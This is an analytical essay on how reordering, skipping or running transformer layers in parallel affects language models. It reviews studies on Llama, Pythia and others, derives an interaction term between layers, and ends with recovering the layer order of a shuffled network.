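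Random order may do better than reverse order because it keeps more of the original sequence, which is essentially the explanation Sun and colleagues give. A reversed block has a tau of −1, while random orders average 0.

They found it curious that parallel running did worse than reversal. The averaging may be to blame. If $M$ layers all read the same state $h$ and the model averages their results, the next state is

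$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(h)$$

When ten layers run in parallel this way, each update enters the stream at a tenth of its usual strength, which is not very different from skipping all ten. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) added the parallel updates at full strength instead. In the same model, this did about as much damage as shuffling a similar stretch of layers. Parallel running therefore probably ranks third because of how Sun and colleagues combined the updates, rather than because the layers depend on each other's outputs.

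The results carried over to Mistral-7B, whose design is close to Llama's. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. Garcia's closest swaps were also worse in a Pythia model than in Llama-3.1-8B. Tolerance for reordering therefore seems to vary between model families of similar design, though nobody has shown why.

### From reordering to a shared space

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space that excludes the first and last few layers.

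Llama2-7B still performs fairly well on LAMBADA when a single middle layer is skipped or swapped with its neighbour. The states at different layers of the 40-layer Llama2-13B fall into four or five groups when compared by average cosine similarity: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters have similar groups, and the last group is always a single layer.

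Sun and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the layers with similar states are also the ones that tolerate changes. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports a similar match in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, after comparing the token predictions read from each layer's state. The predictions changed sharply at layer 6, where skipping or repeating blocks also did the most harm. From layer 25 on, the predictions were alike and skipping blocks did little harm.

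Small updates could explain both why states are similar across layers and why the model tolerates reordering, so the match between these findings is weaker evidence for a shared space than it seems. A layer that barely changes the state leaves it similar to the previous one, and moving or removing that layer does little harm. Both could happen even if layers read directions differently. A mean vector common to the states could also inflate their cosine similarities.

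The best evidence that the middle layers still make useful updates when run out of order is that reordering them hurt the model less than skipping them all. If their updates were useless whenever they received an unfamiliar state, the model would have done better without them.

This supports mutual readability, but not conclusively, because part of a layer's update may be nearly the same for every text. Moving the layer keeps that constant part, while deleting the layer removes it, so moving could hurt performance less than deleting even if the moved layer no longer read its input properly. Neither study tested this by comparing moved layers with layers replaced by their average updates. Lad and colleagues considered using average updates for their deletions but used zero to stay consistent with their swaps.

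Even if a model scored well on benchmarks with its middle layers reordered, that would not show that feature directions keep their meaning throughout those layers. A layer can write something useful while misreading some of the features in its input, and benchmark scores do not identify which ones.

### What a gradual loss amounts to

Calvo González and colleagues shuffled stretches of layers in Llama2-7B, drawing a new random order for every forward pass, and measured perplexity on web text and other documents. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity from 6.2 in the intact model to 9.1.

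They call this impact surprisingly low, and it is low compared with the collapse one might expect from scrambling a third of a network. Perplexity still rises by 47%, or $\ln(9.1/6.2) \approx 0.38$ nats per token, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls from 16% to 11%. These layers can still do much of their work in the wrong order, but the order affects how well they do it.

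The same goes for single swaps. If a model keeps 95% of its top predictions, one token in twenty changes, and if it keeps 72%, more than one in four change. A model writing a long answer uses its own earlier tokens as input, so an early change can alter everything after it.

Scores on some benchmarks drop noticeably only after the model has lost a fairly large amount of ability. Calvo González and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on several benchmarks while running neighbouring layers in pairs, so that both layers in a pair read nearly the same state. This disturbs the model less than a shuffle, since each layer mainly misses its partner's update. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as the stretch of paired layers grows. MMLU is an exam covering many subjects, and PIQA asks about everyday physical situations.

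| Layers in pairs | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 52.0 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| 18–28 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| 14–28 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 12–28 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| 10–28 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Share of above-chance score left in the last row | 49% | 74% | 92% | 94% |

MMLU scores show practically no drop at first, then lose half their margin above chance over the next four layers. PIQA scores hardly change. Sun and colleagues describe most of their results as "graceful degradation", but that phrase can cover quite different curves, and whether a model seems to tolerate a change depends heavily on the test.

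### Where in the stack, and how far

The first and last layers are the most fragile in nearly every study. Calvo González and colleagues found that shuffling the early layers or the last two greatly increased perplexity. How many layers count as "early" depends on the model. Lad and colleagues saw a catastrophic effect only at the first layer, while the boundary in Qwen3-8B is at layer 6.

This fits the measurements of the states themselves. The first few layers and the last one transform the stream in ways that the middle layers do not, so a layer moved into or out of these regions receives an input that differs most from its usual one. Layers 15 to 25 of Llama2-7B lie at 47% to 78% of the depth, almost entirely within the third stage proposed by Lad and colleagues. The model still works when these layers are shuffled, as we would expect if the proposal is right, but testing the proposal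 would require shuffling equally long stretches that cross a stage boundary.

The distance between reordered layers also matters. Garcia's swaps did more harm when the two layers were further apart. Calvo González and colleagues got the same perplexity, 9.1, from running neighbouring layers together in pairs from layer 4 to 29 as from shuffling layers 15 to 25. Pairing changed more than twice as many layers but kept the pairs in order. Running layers together in triplets worked less well.

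*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a counterweight to the language-model results. It studies TabPFN-3, a transformer that reads a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. The team reordered the 24 layers of the model's main stack and measured accuracy on 60 datasets.

| Order | Mean accuracy | Datasets where the trained order was better |
|---|---|---|
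| As trained | 80.6% | |
| Reversed | 68.2% | 56 |
| Shuffled | 65.0% | 58 |

In the trained order, the model's states spread over more dimensions in the early layers and contract into fewer near the output. With the layers reversed or shuffled, the contraction was weaker on all 60 datasets, and on average it nearly vanished.

The loss of 12 to 16 points is not directly comparable with the Llama results, because Gong and colleagues reordered the whole stack, including its first and last layers. But six earlier layers had already processed the table, so the stack's first layer was not reading raw input. Reversing the layers did slightly less damage here than shuffling them, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found, so the damage can't depend only on how many pairs of layers are reversed.

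Repeating a single layer also seems to have done less damage than in Llama 2. On ten datasets, replacing the full stack with copies of one layer lowered scores by 8.8 points on average, less than shuffling did on the 60 datasets. Because the datasets differ, this is only a hint that the ranking of harms in Llama 2 may not hold for transformers in general.

### Problems that take several steps

Reordering layers should most hurt problems that are solved in steps, because the layer that computes one result should have to run before the layer that uses it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, scores on GSM8K and ARC did fall more steeply than scores on the other benchmarks under most changes, and GSM8K was the only benchmark that did not decline gradually when layers ran in parallel. They conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than common-sense tasks do.

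In one example, the model had to work out the cost of three sets of clothes. With some middle layers running in parallel, it set up every multiplication correctly but got the products wrong, giving $16.50 \times 3$ as 50.50 and $42 \times 3$ as 142.

The conclusion that layer order matters more for reasoning goes further than the evidence, because losses on GSM8K were also steeper when Sun and colleagues skipped layers, which keeps the remaining layers in order. GSM8K performance may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. To show that order itself matters more for reasoning, one would have to compare the two losses within each task and find that the loss from shuffling, relative to the loss from skipping, is larger for reasoning than for other tasks.

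There are good reasons to expect GSM8K scores to be sensitive to changes to the model in general. An answer to a GSM8K problem runs over many tokens, and one wrong digit can make it wrong. If a change left each token intact with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all the tokens in a run of 20 would be intact only 36% of the time. Multiple-choice scores should be less sensitive because each answer requires only one correct comparison.

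That doesn't explain the drop on ARC, which is multiple choice, but difficulty might. In the experiment with paired layers, ARC-Challenge lost far more of its above-chance score than ARC-Easy, although both consist of science questions. MMLU, which tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning, lost the most. On hard questions the right answer often leads by only a small margin, so a small disturbance can change the model's choice.

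*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that removing single middle or deep layers sharply reduced GSM8K accuracy in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the latter of which has a "thinking mode" that makes it write out its reasoning first. These experiments again deleted layers rather than reordering them, so they don't show whether order matters.

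#### Do models take one step per layer?

The argument for reasoning also assumes that models use successive layers for successive steps. Studies of this have reached different answers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Layers in the first half of the model built on each other's output. Those in the second half hardly did, although skipping one still changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. Shuffling the second half of such a model should therefore do much less harm than shuffling the first. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used later layers for questions with more steps, and the later parts of an arithmetic calculation did not take place in later layers.

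*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled task. The model reads a short family story, such as one in which Michael has a son and the son has a sister, and must complete the last sentence with a single word for how two people are related. Each answer requires combining two to ten family links. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed correct answers to easy stories several layers before correct answers to hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited, but it was clearer after they fine-tuned models on the task.

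Even when a model combines several facts, the steps may not appear in the expected order. To name the mother of a book's author, one would first identify the author. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in Llama 3 the final answer to such questions was often readable from the states at an earlier layer than the intermediate answer, and that this became more common as the number of steps grew. A word's being readable from a state doesn't show when the model computed or used it, so the result doesn't rule out a hidden sequence of steps. But it makes it less likely that the model simply performs one step per layer.

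The family stories would suit a direct test of whether reasoning depends on layer order. Each answer is one token, so the model must combine all the links in a single forward pass rather than in written steps. If order matters, shuffling layers should hurt accuracy more on ten-link stories than on two-link ones, and that gap should be larger than when the same layers are skipped. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

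### Larger, sparse and reasoning models

The evidence on reordering comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest language models anyone seems to have reordered are the two 8-billion-parameter models Garcia tested. Sun and colleagues also experimented on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, but they only skipped layers in those, with effects similar to those in the 7-billion-parameter model. One of the models Garcia tested, Qwen3-8B, can reason at length before it answers, but Garcia measured its predictions on ordinary text. No one appears to have published a test of how reordering affects long chains of reasoning.

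No study seems to have moved whole layers of a mixture-of-experts model either, though many large models use this design. The nearest evidence is a pilot study in *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers* (2026), which substituted experts between depths in Qwen3-MoE-4B, in both directions, with random exchanges as a control. It reports that experts at different depths are redundant in a structured way. This tests whether one expert can replace another, but provides little evidence about the order of layers.

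Results from ordinary models may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, because moving a layer can change which experts its router picks. If the layer's input changes only slightly, the router may still pick the same experts, and the update will change only a little. But a change large enough to alter the selection sends the token through different networks, which could abruptly change the output on some tokens. An average over a long text would partly hide this effect. In a model like gpt-oss, swapping neighbouring layers would also exchange one that attends to the whole text with one that attends to only 128 tokens.

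Some new models are designed without a fixed layer order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the order of its layers for each input, and it used different orders for different languages and scripts. Because such a model is trained with its layers in many orders, its flexibility is weak evidence of what layers learn when they always run in the same order.

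## What a layer shuffle measures about interaction

Llama 2 keeps much of its ability when its middle layers run in a random order, but those layers may still depend strongly on each other. Swapping two layers replaces the first layer's effect on the second with the second's effect on the first. The swap therefore tests the difference between these two effects, which can be small even when both are large.

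### The interaction term

Let layer $i$ run first and layer $j$ second. (Here $h$ can stand for the states of all tokens at once, so the algebra covers attention too.) The state after both layers is

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big)$$

Adding and subtracting $g_j(h)$ separates what layer $j$ would have written anyway from what it writes because layer $i$ ran first:

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + D_{ij}, \qquad D_{ij} = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

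$D_{ij}$ is the interaction. Reversing the order leaves the first three terms unchanged and makes the last $D_{ji} = g_i(h + g_j(h)) - g_i(h)$. Subtracting the altered state from the original gives what each intervention removes.

| Change to the model | Original state minus altered state |
|---|---|
| Swap layers $i$ and $j$ | $D_{ij} - D_{ji}$ |
| Run both on the same input and add both updates | $D_{ij}$ |
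| Delete layer $i$ | $g_i(h) + D_{ij}$ |
| Replace layer $j$ with a copy of layer $i$ | $g_j(h) - g_i(h) + D_{ij} - D_{ii}$ |

Only the second row isolates the interaction. A swap also introduces $D_{ji}$, which never occurs in the trained model because layer $j$ always runs after layer $i$.

When the updates are small, the interaction is approximately the derivative of one update multiplied by the other update:

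$$D_{ij} - D_{ji} \approx g_j'(h)\,g_i(h) - g_i'(h)\,g_j(h)$$

The right-hand side is a Lie bracket, or commutator. In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) proved this for the attention sublayer and the MLP within one layer. They point out that the effect of reversing the order depends on the whole bracket, while the effect of running the two in parallel depends only on its first term, so one effect cannot be inferred from the other. Their proof requires only that the functions be smooth, so it also applies to whole layers.

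To the same approximation, shuffling many layers changes the state by the sum of these brackets over every pair of layers whose order is reversed. A random order involves many brackets, which may add up or partly cancel, while swapping two neighbours involves only one.

### Three small cases

In the first case, layer $i$ reads and writes only the first coordinate, and layer $j$ only the second. Neither update depends on the other, so both interactions are zero and the order makes no difference. This would hold even if layer $i$ stored its information in a format that layer $j$ would completely misread, because layer $j$ never reads the first coordinate. Swapping the layers therefore can't show whether they share a format here.

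Normalisation prevents a real transformer from reaching this case exactly. If the state is $(1, 1)$ and layer $i$ adds 1 to the first coordinate, the root mean square rises from 1 to 1.58. Layer $j$, which reads the second coordinate, then receives 0.63 instead of 1. The effect is usually much smaller in a stream with thousands of coordinates. For example, an update perpendicular to the state and a tenth as long increases the state's length by only 0.5%.

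In the second case, layer $i$ multiplies the state by 1.5 and layer $j$ multiplies it by 2. Their updates are $g_i(h) = 0.5h$ and $g_j(h) = h$. Either order gives $3h$, so swapping the layers doesn't change the output. But computing both updates from $h$ and adding them to it gives $2.5h$. The $0.5h$ difference is the interaction, which is as large as layer $i$'s update to $h$.

The final normalisation would hide the difference between $2.5h$ and $3h$, because they point in the same direction. It would not hide the difference for two layers that each turn the state by 90 degrees. Starting from $(1, 0)$, these layers reach $(-1, 0)$ in either order. Each update computed from the original state is $(-1, 1)$, so running the layers in parallel gives $(-1, 2)$, which points in a different direction. The interaction is $(0, -2)$, which is longer than either update.

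In the third case, one layer writes what the next one reads. Layer $i$ copies the first coordinate into the second, and layer $j$ copies the second into the third:

$$g_i(h) = (0, h_1, 0), \qquad g_j(h) = (0, 0, h_2)$$

Starting from $(1, 0, 0)$, the trained order gives $(1, 1, 1)$. With the layers swapped, layer $j$ reads a zero from the second coordinate and writes nothing, so the result is $(1, 1, 0)$.

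| Case | In order | Reversed | In parallel | $D_{ij}$ | $D_{ji}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | same | same | same | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling by 1.5 and 2 | $3h$ | $3h$ | $2.5h$ | $0.5h$ | $0.5h$ |
| One writes, the next reads | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | 0 |

An induction circuit works like the third case. Suppose a text contains "red kite" and later "red" again. The first coordinate corresponds to the tokens, the second to the mark on "kite" recording that "red" came right before it, and the third to the prediction of "kite". If the copying head runs before the marking head, the marking head writes its mark too late for the copying head to use it.

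A direction must have the same meaning in two layers only if one layer reads what the other writes. This is also the only case in which swapping them does damage. If a swap does no damage, one possible reason is that neither layer uses the other's output. Shuffle invariance alone is therefore weak evidence that the layers pass information in a shared format.

### Does a harmless swap mean a small interaction?

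Garcia used swap distance to choose layers for deletion. Part of the justification is that if the order of two layers makes little difference, then $D_{ij}$ must be small, and the pair's combined effect is close to $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$. This doesn't follow, because a difference of zero only shows that the two interactions are equal, not that they are small. The order of the two scalings makes no difference, for example, but the formula gives $2.5h$ where the correct answer is $3h$.

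An appendix to the same paper gives the first-order formula for a swap and explains how its terms can cancel. If two neighbouring layers compute nearly the same function, then $g_i \approx g_j$ and $g_i' \approx g_j'$, so the two products are nearly equal, whether or not they are small. The appendix also suggests that the terms might cancel in some models with rotary encoding even where the layers differ, but it doesn't measure this. Garcia presents the whole argument as supported by the deletion results, not as a proof.

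The opposite error is possible too. Suppose a model is trained with the two copying layers in the other order, so that the layer reading the second coordinate runs before the layer that writes it. The trained result is $(1, 1, 0)$, and the interaction is zero. Swapping the layers gives $(1, 1, 1)$. The swap does damage even though neither layer depended on the other, because it creates an interaction that the trained model never had.

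What does follow from a swap is an inequality:

$$\lVert D_{ij} - D_{ji}\rVert \le \lVert D_{ij}\rVert + \lVert D_{ji}\rVert$$

A swap can change the state a lot only if at least one of the two interactions is large, but that may be the interaction that occurs only in the swapped order. Running the two layers in parallel at full strength and measuring what is lost would show whether layer $j$ depends on layer $i$ in the trained model.

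### Small updates nearly commute

Layers can also appear to commute because their updates are small. If the two copying layers from before each copy only a tenth of what they read, then starting from $(1, 0, 0)$, the trained order gives $(1, 0.1, 0.01)$ and the reversed order gives $(1, 0.1, 0)$. The swap changes the state by only about 1% of its length, which is negligible, but it changes layer $j$'s update by 100%, because that update still depends entirely on layer $i$.

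If every layer's update and its derivatives shrink by a factor of ten, deleting a layer generally changes the state about a tenth as much, and swapping two layers changes it about a hundredth as much. Something similar happens in late layers as the residual stream grows, because a state with a larger norm makes each layer less sensitive to what the others added.

A deeper model can look far more tolerant of swaps between neighbouring layers even when its computation depends just as much on layer order. Suppose, as a rough guide, that swapping two layers with updates of size $\varepsilon$ moves the state by $\varepsilon^2$, and that a model makes a total change of size 1. With 10 layers, each update has size 0.1 and a neighbour swap moves the state by 0.01. With 40 layers, each update has size 0.025 and a swap moves the state by about 0.0006, sixteen times less. But a random order reverses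 about 22 pairs of layers in the 10-layer model and 390 in the 40-layer model. If the effects of those reversals add up, a full shuffle moves the state by nearly the same amount in both models, about 0.23 and 0.24.

A swap or shuffle score therefore needs a baseline. An untrained model of the same design is the obvious choice, since its layers have not been trained to work either together or independently. The score has to be measured on the states, relative to the size of the updates, because output KL is small in an untrained model whatever the layer order. Garcia's figures for untrained Pythia models can't serve as the baseline because they give only the difference between the replacement and swap distances.

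### From the state to the output

Output KL adds further distortions. If a change to the model alters the score of each possible token $k$ by a small amount $\delta_k$, then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$$

The KL is proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change divides the KL by 4. If we halve every update in a model, and later layers pass small changes on roughly in proportion, then replacing one layer with another changes the state half as much, and the KL falls by a factor of 4. Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the state a quarter as much, so its KL falls by a factor of 16. The ratio of swap distance to replacement distance therefore falls by a factor of 4, even though the layers relate to each other as before.

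Garcia found average ratios of 1.37, 1.01 and 0.60 in small models with 6, 12 and 24 layers, respectively, trained for 10,000 steps. Garcia takes the trend as a sign that deeper models develop layers with more similar functions. But the ratio would also fall if each layer in a deeper model made smaller updates to the residual stream. Comparing the ratios at equal update sizes would help distinguish the two explanations.

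The layers between the swap and the output also affect how much damage the swap does. Garcia estimated the norm of $g'(h)$, the largest factor by which a layer's update can magnify a small change in its input, for every layer of two 24-layer models, using ten texts per layer. In GPT-2 Medium the average norm fell from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20. In Pythia-410M it rose from 1.05 at layer 12 to 12.3 at the last layer. Garcia suggests that damage fades through the late layers of GPT-2 and grows through those of Pythia, which would explain why replacing a layer does more harm in Pythia.

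The Pythia half of this explanation is plausible, although the error from a replacement may not lie in the direction the layer magnifies most. The GPT-2 half has a gap, because a norm below 1 does not guarantee that damage fades. The skip connection also carries a small change $\delta$ forward, so the change leaves the layer as $\delta + g'(h)\,\delta$. If $g'(h)$ has a norm of 0.75, the change could shrink to 0.25 times its original size or grow to 1.75 times.

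Some changes to the state never reach the output. The final normalisation removes any change in the state's length, and the softmax output stays the same when all token scores rise equally. Later layers can also partly compensate for damage. A swap can therefore change the state substantially and still produce a low output KL.

#### A commutator measured on the state

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose measuring order sensitivity directly on the model's internal activity. For two parts of a model, $A$ and $B$, and a batch of inputs $X$, their score is

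$$\Delta_{A,B}(X) = \lVert A(B(X)) - B(A(X))\rVert_F$$

For whole layers with their skip connections, this score is exactly the size of $D_{ij} - D_{ji}$ over the batch. It is intended for software that runs a model, which could reorder or merge two operations when the score is below a threshold (0.10 by default) and keep them in sequence when it is higher.

The score avoids the distortions of the later layers, but it isn't divided by the size of the states or the updates. It therefore grows with the batch and with the length of the stream, and a threshold of 0.10 means something different at every depth. Because the score is a difference between two orders, it also misses interactions that cancel. Chang and Chang suggest that a low score marks parts that could safely run in parallel, but the two scalings would score zero and still give the wrong result in parallel.

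It is unknown whether the score predicts changes in the output. Chang and Chang planned to test this, with randomly initialised networks as one of the baselines, but their paper reports no measurements, and the values in its plots are only illustrative.

### Measuring the interaction itself

One can isolate the interaction by computing a layer's update with and without the other layer's contribution. Mudarisov and colleagues did this inside single layers. They measured how much the MLP's output changed when the MLP read the state from before the attention sublayer wrote to it, which is $D_{ij}$ for the two sublayers, and divided that change by the size of the MLP's output. Then they ran attention and MLP in parallel in a growing number of layers, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring layers.

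| Model | Lowest scores first | Highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 layers, loss +0.02 | 4 layers, loss +0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 layers, loss +0.009 | 4 layers, loss +0.71 |

Losing a small interaction did little harm, but losing a large one did a lot, even when it was lost in far fewer layers. The score is measured on the state and doesn't account for the effects of later layers, yet it still tracked the harm, which suggests that later layers preserve at least some of the relationship. In Pythia, attention and MLP receive the same input by design, so this particular interaction does not exist there.

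#### Interactions among several layers

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, extended the measurement to groups of two to six neighbouring layers. They wanted the part of a group's effect that appears only when all its layers run. Let $F^S(h)$ be the state after running only the layers in a set $S$, in their trained order, and skipping the others. For a group $T$, the joint part is

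$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\,F^S(h)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of layers in $S$. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule from counting. For two layers it gives

$$U_{\{i,j\}} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + h = D_{ij}$$

The three-way interaction among layers is the result of running all three, minus the results of running each pair, plus the results of running each layer alone, minus the untouched input.

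The alternating sum isolates the part of the output that needs every layer, as a longer chain of copying layers shows. Suppose three layers in turn copy the first coordinate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. Starting from $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, all three together give $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, but skipping any one of them leaves the fourth coordinate at zero. The first three coordinates cancel in the alternating sum, leaving $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$.

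The sum can also be written as a combination of updates by the last layer in the group, each computed after a different selection of the earlier layers. Kim and Lim therefore divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the update the last layer writes in the original model. A value near 0 means the last layer's update does not require all the earlier layers jointly. A value near 1 means the joint part is about as large as the update. The ratio can exceed 1 because the parts can point in opposing directions, so it isn't a percentage of the update.

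#### Growth during training

Kim and Lim measured this on Wikipedia text at successive stages of training in seven models: five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. The table shows the first and last measurements for four of them.

| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
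| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and group size. The smallest increase was 1.62-fold, for pairs in Pythia-1B, and the largest was 64-fold, for groups of six in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed near their starting level for about the first 2 billion training tokens and then began to rise.

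Some of the interaction between layers is present before training, so trained values need a baseline. In untrained Pythia models, the interaction between neighbours is already 0.30 to 0.43 times the size of the second layer's update. More than half of a trained value of 0.54 would therefore be there without any learning. OLMo and Amber have no untrained version to compare with, so Kim and Lim used the earliest one available. OLMo had already trained on 4 billion tokens by then, so the growth in its interaction may be understated.

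The large factors for groups of six mostly reflect tiny starting values. The rise from 0.54 for pairs to 1.40 for groups of six in Pythia-6.9B also doesn't show that six-way cooperation is stronger, because the formula combines 2 versions of the last layer's update for a pair but 32 for a group of six. If those versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, their combination would be 1.41 times as long as a single version for a pair and 5.66 times as long for a group of six. Kim and Lim advise comparing values only within one group size.

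It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from later layers becoming more sensitive to what earlier layers write. For a pair, the interaction is approximately $g_j'(h)\,g_i(h)$, and the measure divides it by layer $j$'s update but not by layer $i$'s. If layer $i$'s updates grow relative to the stream during training, the value rises even if layer $j$ has not become more sensitive to them. Kim and Lim mention this limitation.

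The shrinking advantage of swaps in Garcia's 24-layer models also supports this. In a longer run, the average ratio of swap distance to replacement distance rose to 0.83 with absolute positions and 0.68 with rotary positions after 30,000 steps. We would expect this rise if interactions grew faster than the updates.

#### Removing the joint part

To test whether the joint part affects the output, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream just after the group's last layer. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's.

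| Model | Pair: joint part | Pair: random | Three: joint part | Three: random | Six: joint part | Six: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 | 3.0 | 809 | 2.0 | 1,253 | 898 |
| OLMo-1B | 218 | 18.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 19.8 | 7.8 |
| Amber-7B | 2.3 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Removing the joint part did more damage than the random vector in all 35 combinations, though in Amber the margin was sometimes very small. For groups of four, for example, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.1 with the joint part removed and 1.04 with the random vector.

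A random vector is a weak control. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, it lies mostly in directions the model hardly uses, so almost any vector the model produces would do more harm. The comparison shows that the joint part lies in directions that matter. Showing that it matters because several layers produced it together would require a control such as an equally long piece of the last layer's ordinary update.

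For a pair, subtracting the joint part is the same as running both layers in parallel and adding their updates, because it leaves $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$. The factor of 6.6 in Pythia-6.9B is therefore surprisingly large, since perplexity rose by a factor of only about 1.5 when Calvo González and colleagues ran neighbouring layers of Llama2-7B in parallel, in 13 pairs at once. Pythia seems to be the less robust family, but the choice of layers may matter more. Kim and Lim's groups cover the whole stack, including the first layers, which Calvo González and colleagues left unchanged. If the published factors are averages over all groups, a few groups near the input with very large factors could dominate them, and the middle layers alone might look much more independent.

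#### Interaction and similarity

Layers with similar states tend to interact less. In all seven models, Kim and Lim found a negative rank correlation between the CKA of two layers and their interaction, from −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B to −0.66 in Pythia-1B. Small updates could again explain both the similarity and the weak interaction, since they barely change the state or the next layer's input.

Interaction and CKA can differ in how well they predict the damage from removing layers. Kim and Lim tested both by removing blocks of two to four consecutive layers. In the Pythia models, removing the blocks with the lowest interaction often did about as little damage as removing those with the highest CKA. In Amber, removing the blocks with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to between 32 and 56, more than removing those with the lowest CKA. Interaction still correlated positively with the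 damage.

However, layers with low interaction can still be important. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 were the pair with the lowest interaction, yet removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233. Removing layers 13 and 14, the pair with the highest interaction, raised it only to 91. Layers 1 and 2 apparently make important contributions that don't depend on each other.

### Layers that are far apart

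Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers. Measuring a group of six layers takes 64 partial runs of the model, and the number doubles with each extra layer, so large groups soon take too much compute. Leaving out distant pairs is a more serious limit than leaving out large groups, because the two heads of an induction circuit don't have to be in neighbouring layers. If the marking head is in layer 5 and the copying head is in layer 9, swapping any two neighbouring layers still leaves the marking head before the copying head.

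Csordás and colleagues studied distant pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B. In one version of their experiment, they removed a single layer's contribution from a later layer's input, left everything in between unchanged, and measured how much the later layer's update changed. This measurement is close to $D_{ij}$ and works for any two layers with the rest of the model intact. When they counted only effects on later tokens, most pairs showed little effect, but a few scattered pairs, some of them far apart, showed a strong one. They interpret these pairs as signs of mechanisms like induction heads.

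They used ten arithmetic problems and recorded the largest change over all tokens. The result therefore shows where strong interactions can occur, not how common they are. A measure that averages over tokens, as Kim and Lim's does, could easily miss a pair that interacts only when a text repeats itself. Output KL averaged over ordinary text could miss it for the same reason.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured how well the directions of neighbouring layers line up and concluded that the layers coordinate weakly at most. This is compatible with Kim and Lim's findings, because a layer can respond to the previous layer's update even when their directions match no better than chance. It then responds no more than it would to an arbitrary vector. Untrained Pythia models show how large that response can be, because their layers have learned no alignment and still have interactions of 0.30 or more.

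### Putting 48 blocks back in order

*I Dropped a Neural Net* shows that the correct order of layers can be recovered exactly in at least one network, even if a swap changes the output very little. The trading firm Jane Street had published a trained residual network as a puzzle, with its matrices shuffled and unlabelled. The network has 48 blocks and predicts one number from 48 measurements. Each block multiplies the state by one matrix to get 96 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the state's original size, and adds the result to the state. The network has no attention or normalisation. The puzzle also supplied 10,000 inputs with the original network's predictions.

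After matching each block's two matrices, the solver still had to find the right one of 48! possible orders. As a crude first guess, the solver sorted the blocks by the size of the numbers in their output matrices, which gave a mean squared difference of 0.076 from the original predictions. The solver then went through all 47 pairs of neighbouring blocks, swapped a pair whenever that reduced the error, and repeated this until no swap reduced it further. After 72 swaps in six rounds, the error was zero.

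Another initial guess, which sorted the blocks by the average length of their updates, had a lower error of 0.037 but needed 122 swaps. Each swap of neighbours changes the number of reversed pairs by exactly one, so the two guesses had at most 72 and 122 of the 1,128 pairs in the wrong order. Their Kendall's tau with the correct order was therefore at least 0.87 and 0.78. Both searches began fairly close to the answer, and the guess with the larger error may well have been closer.

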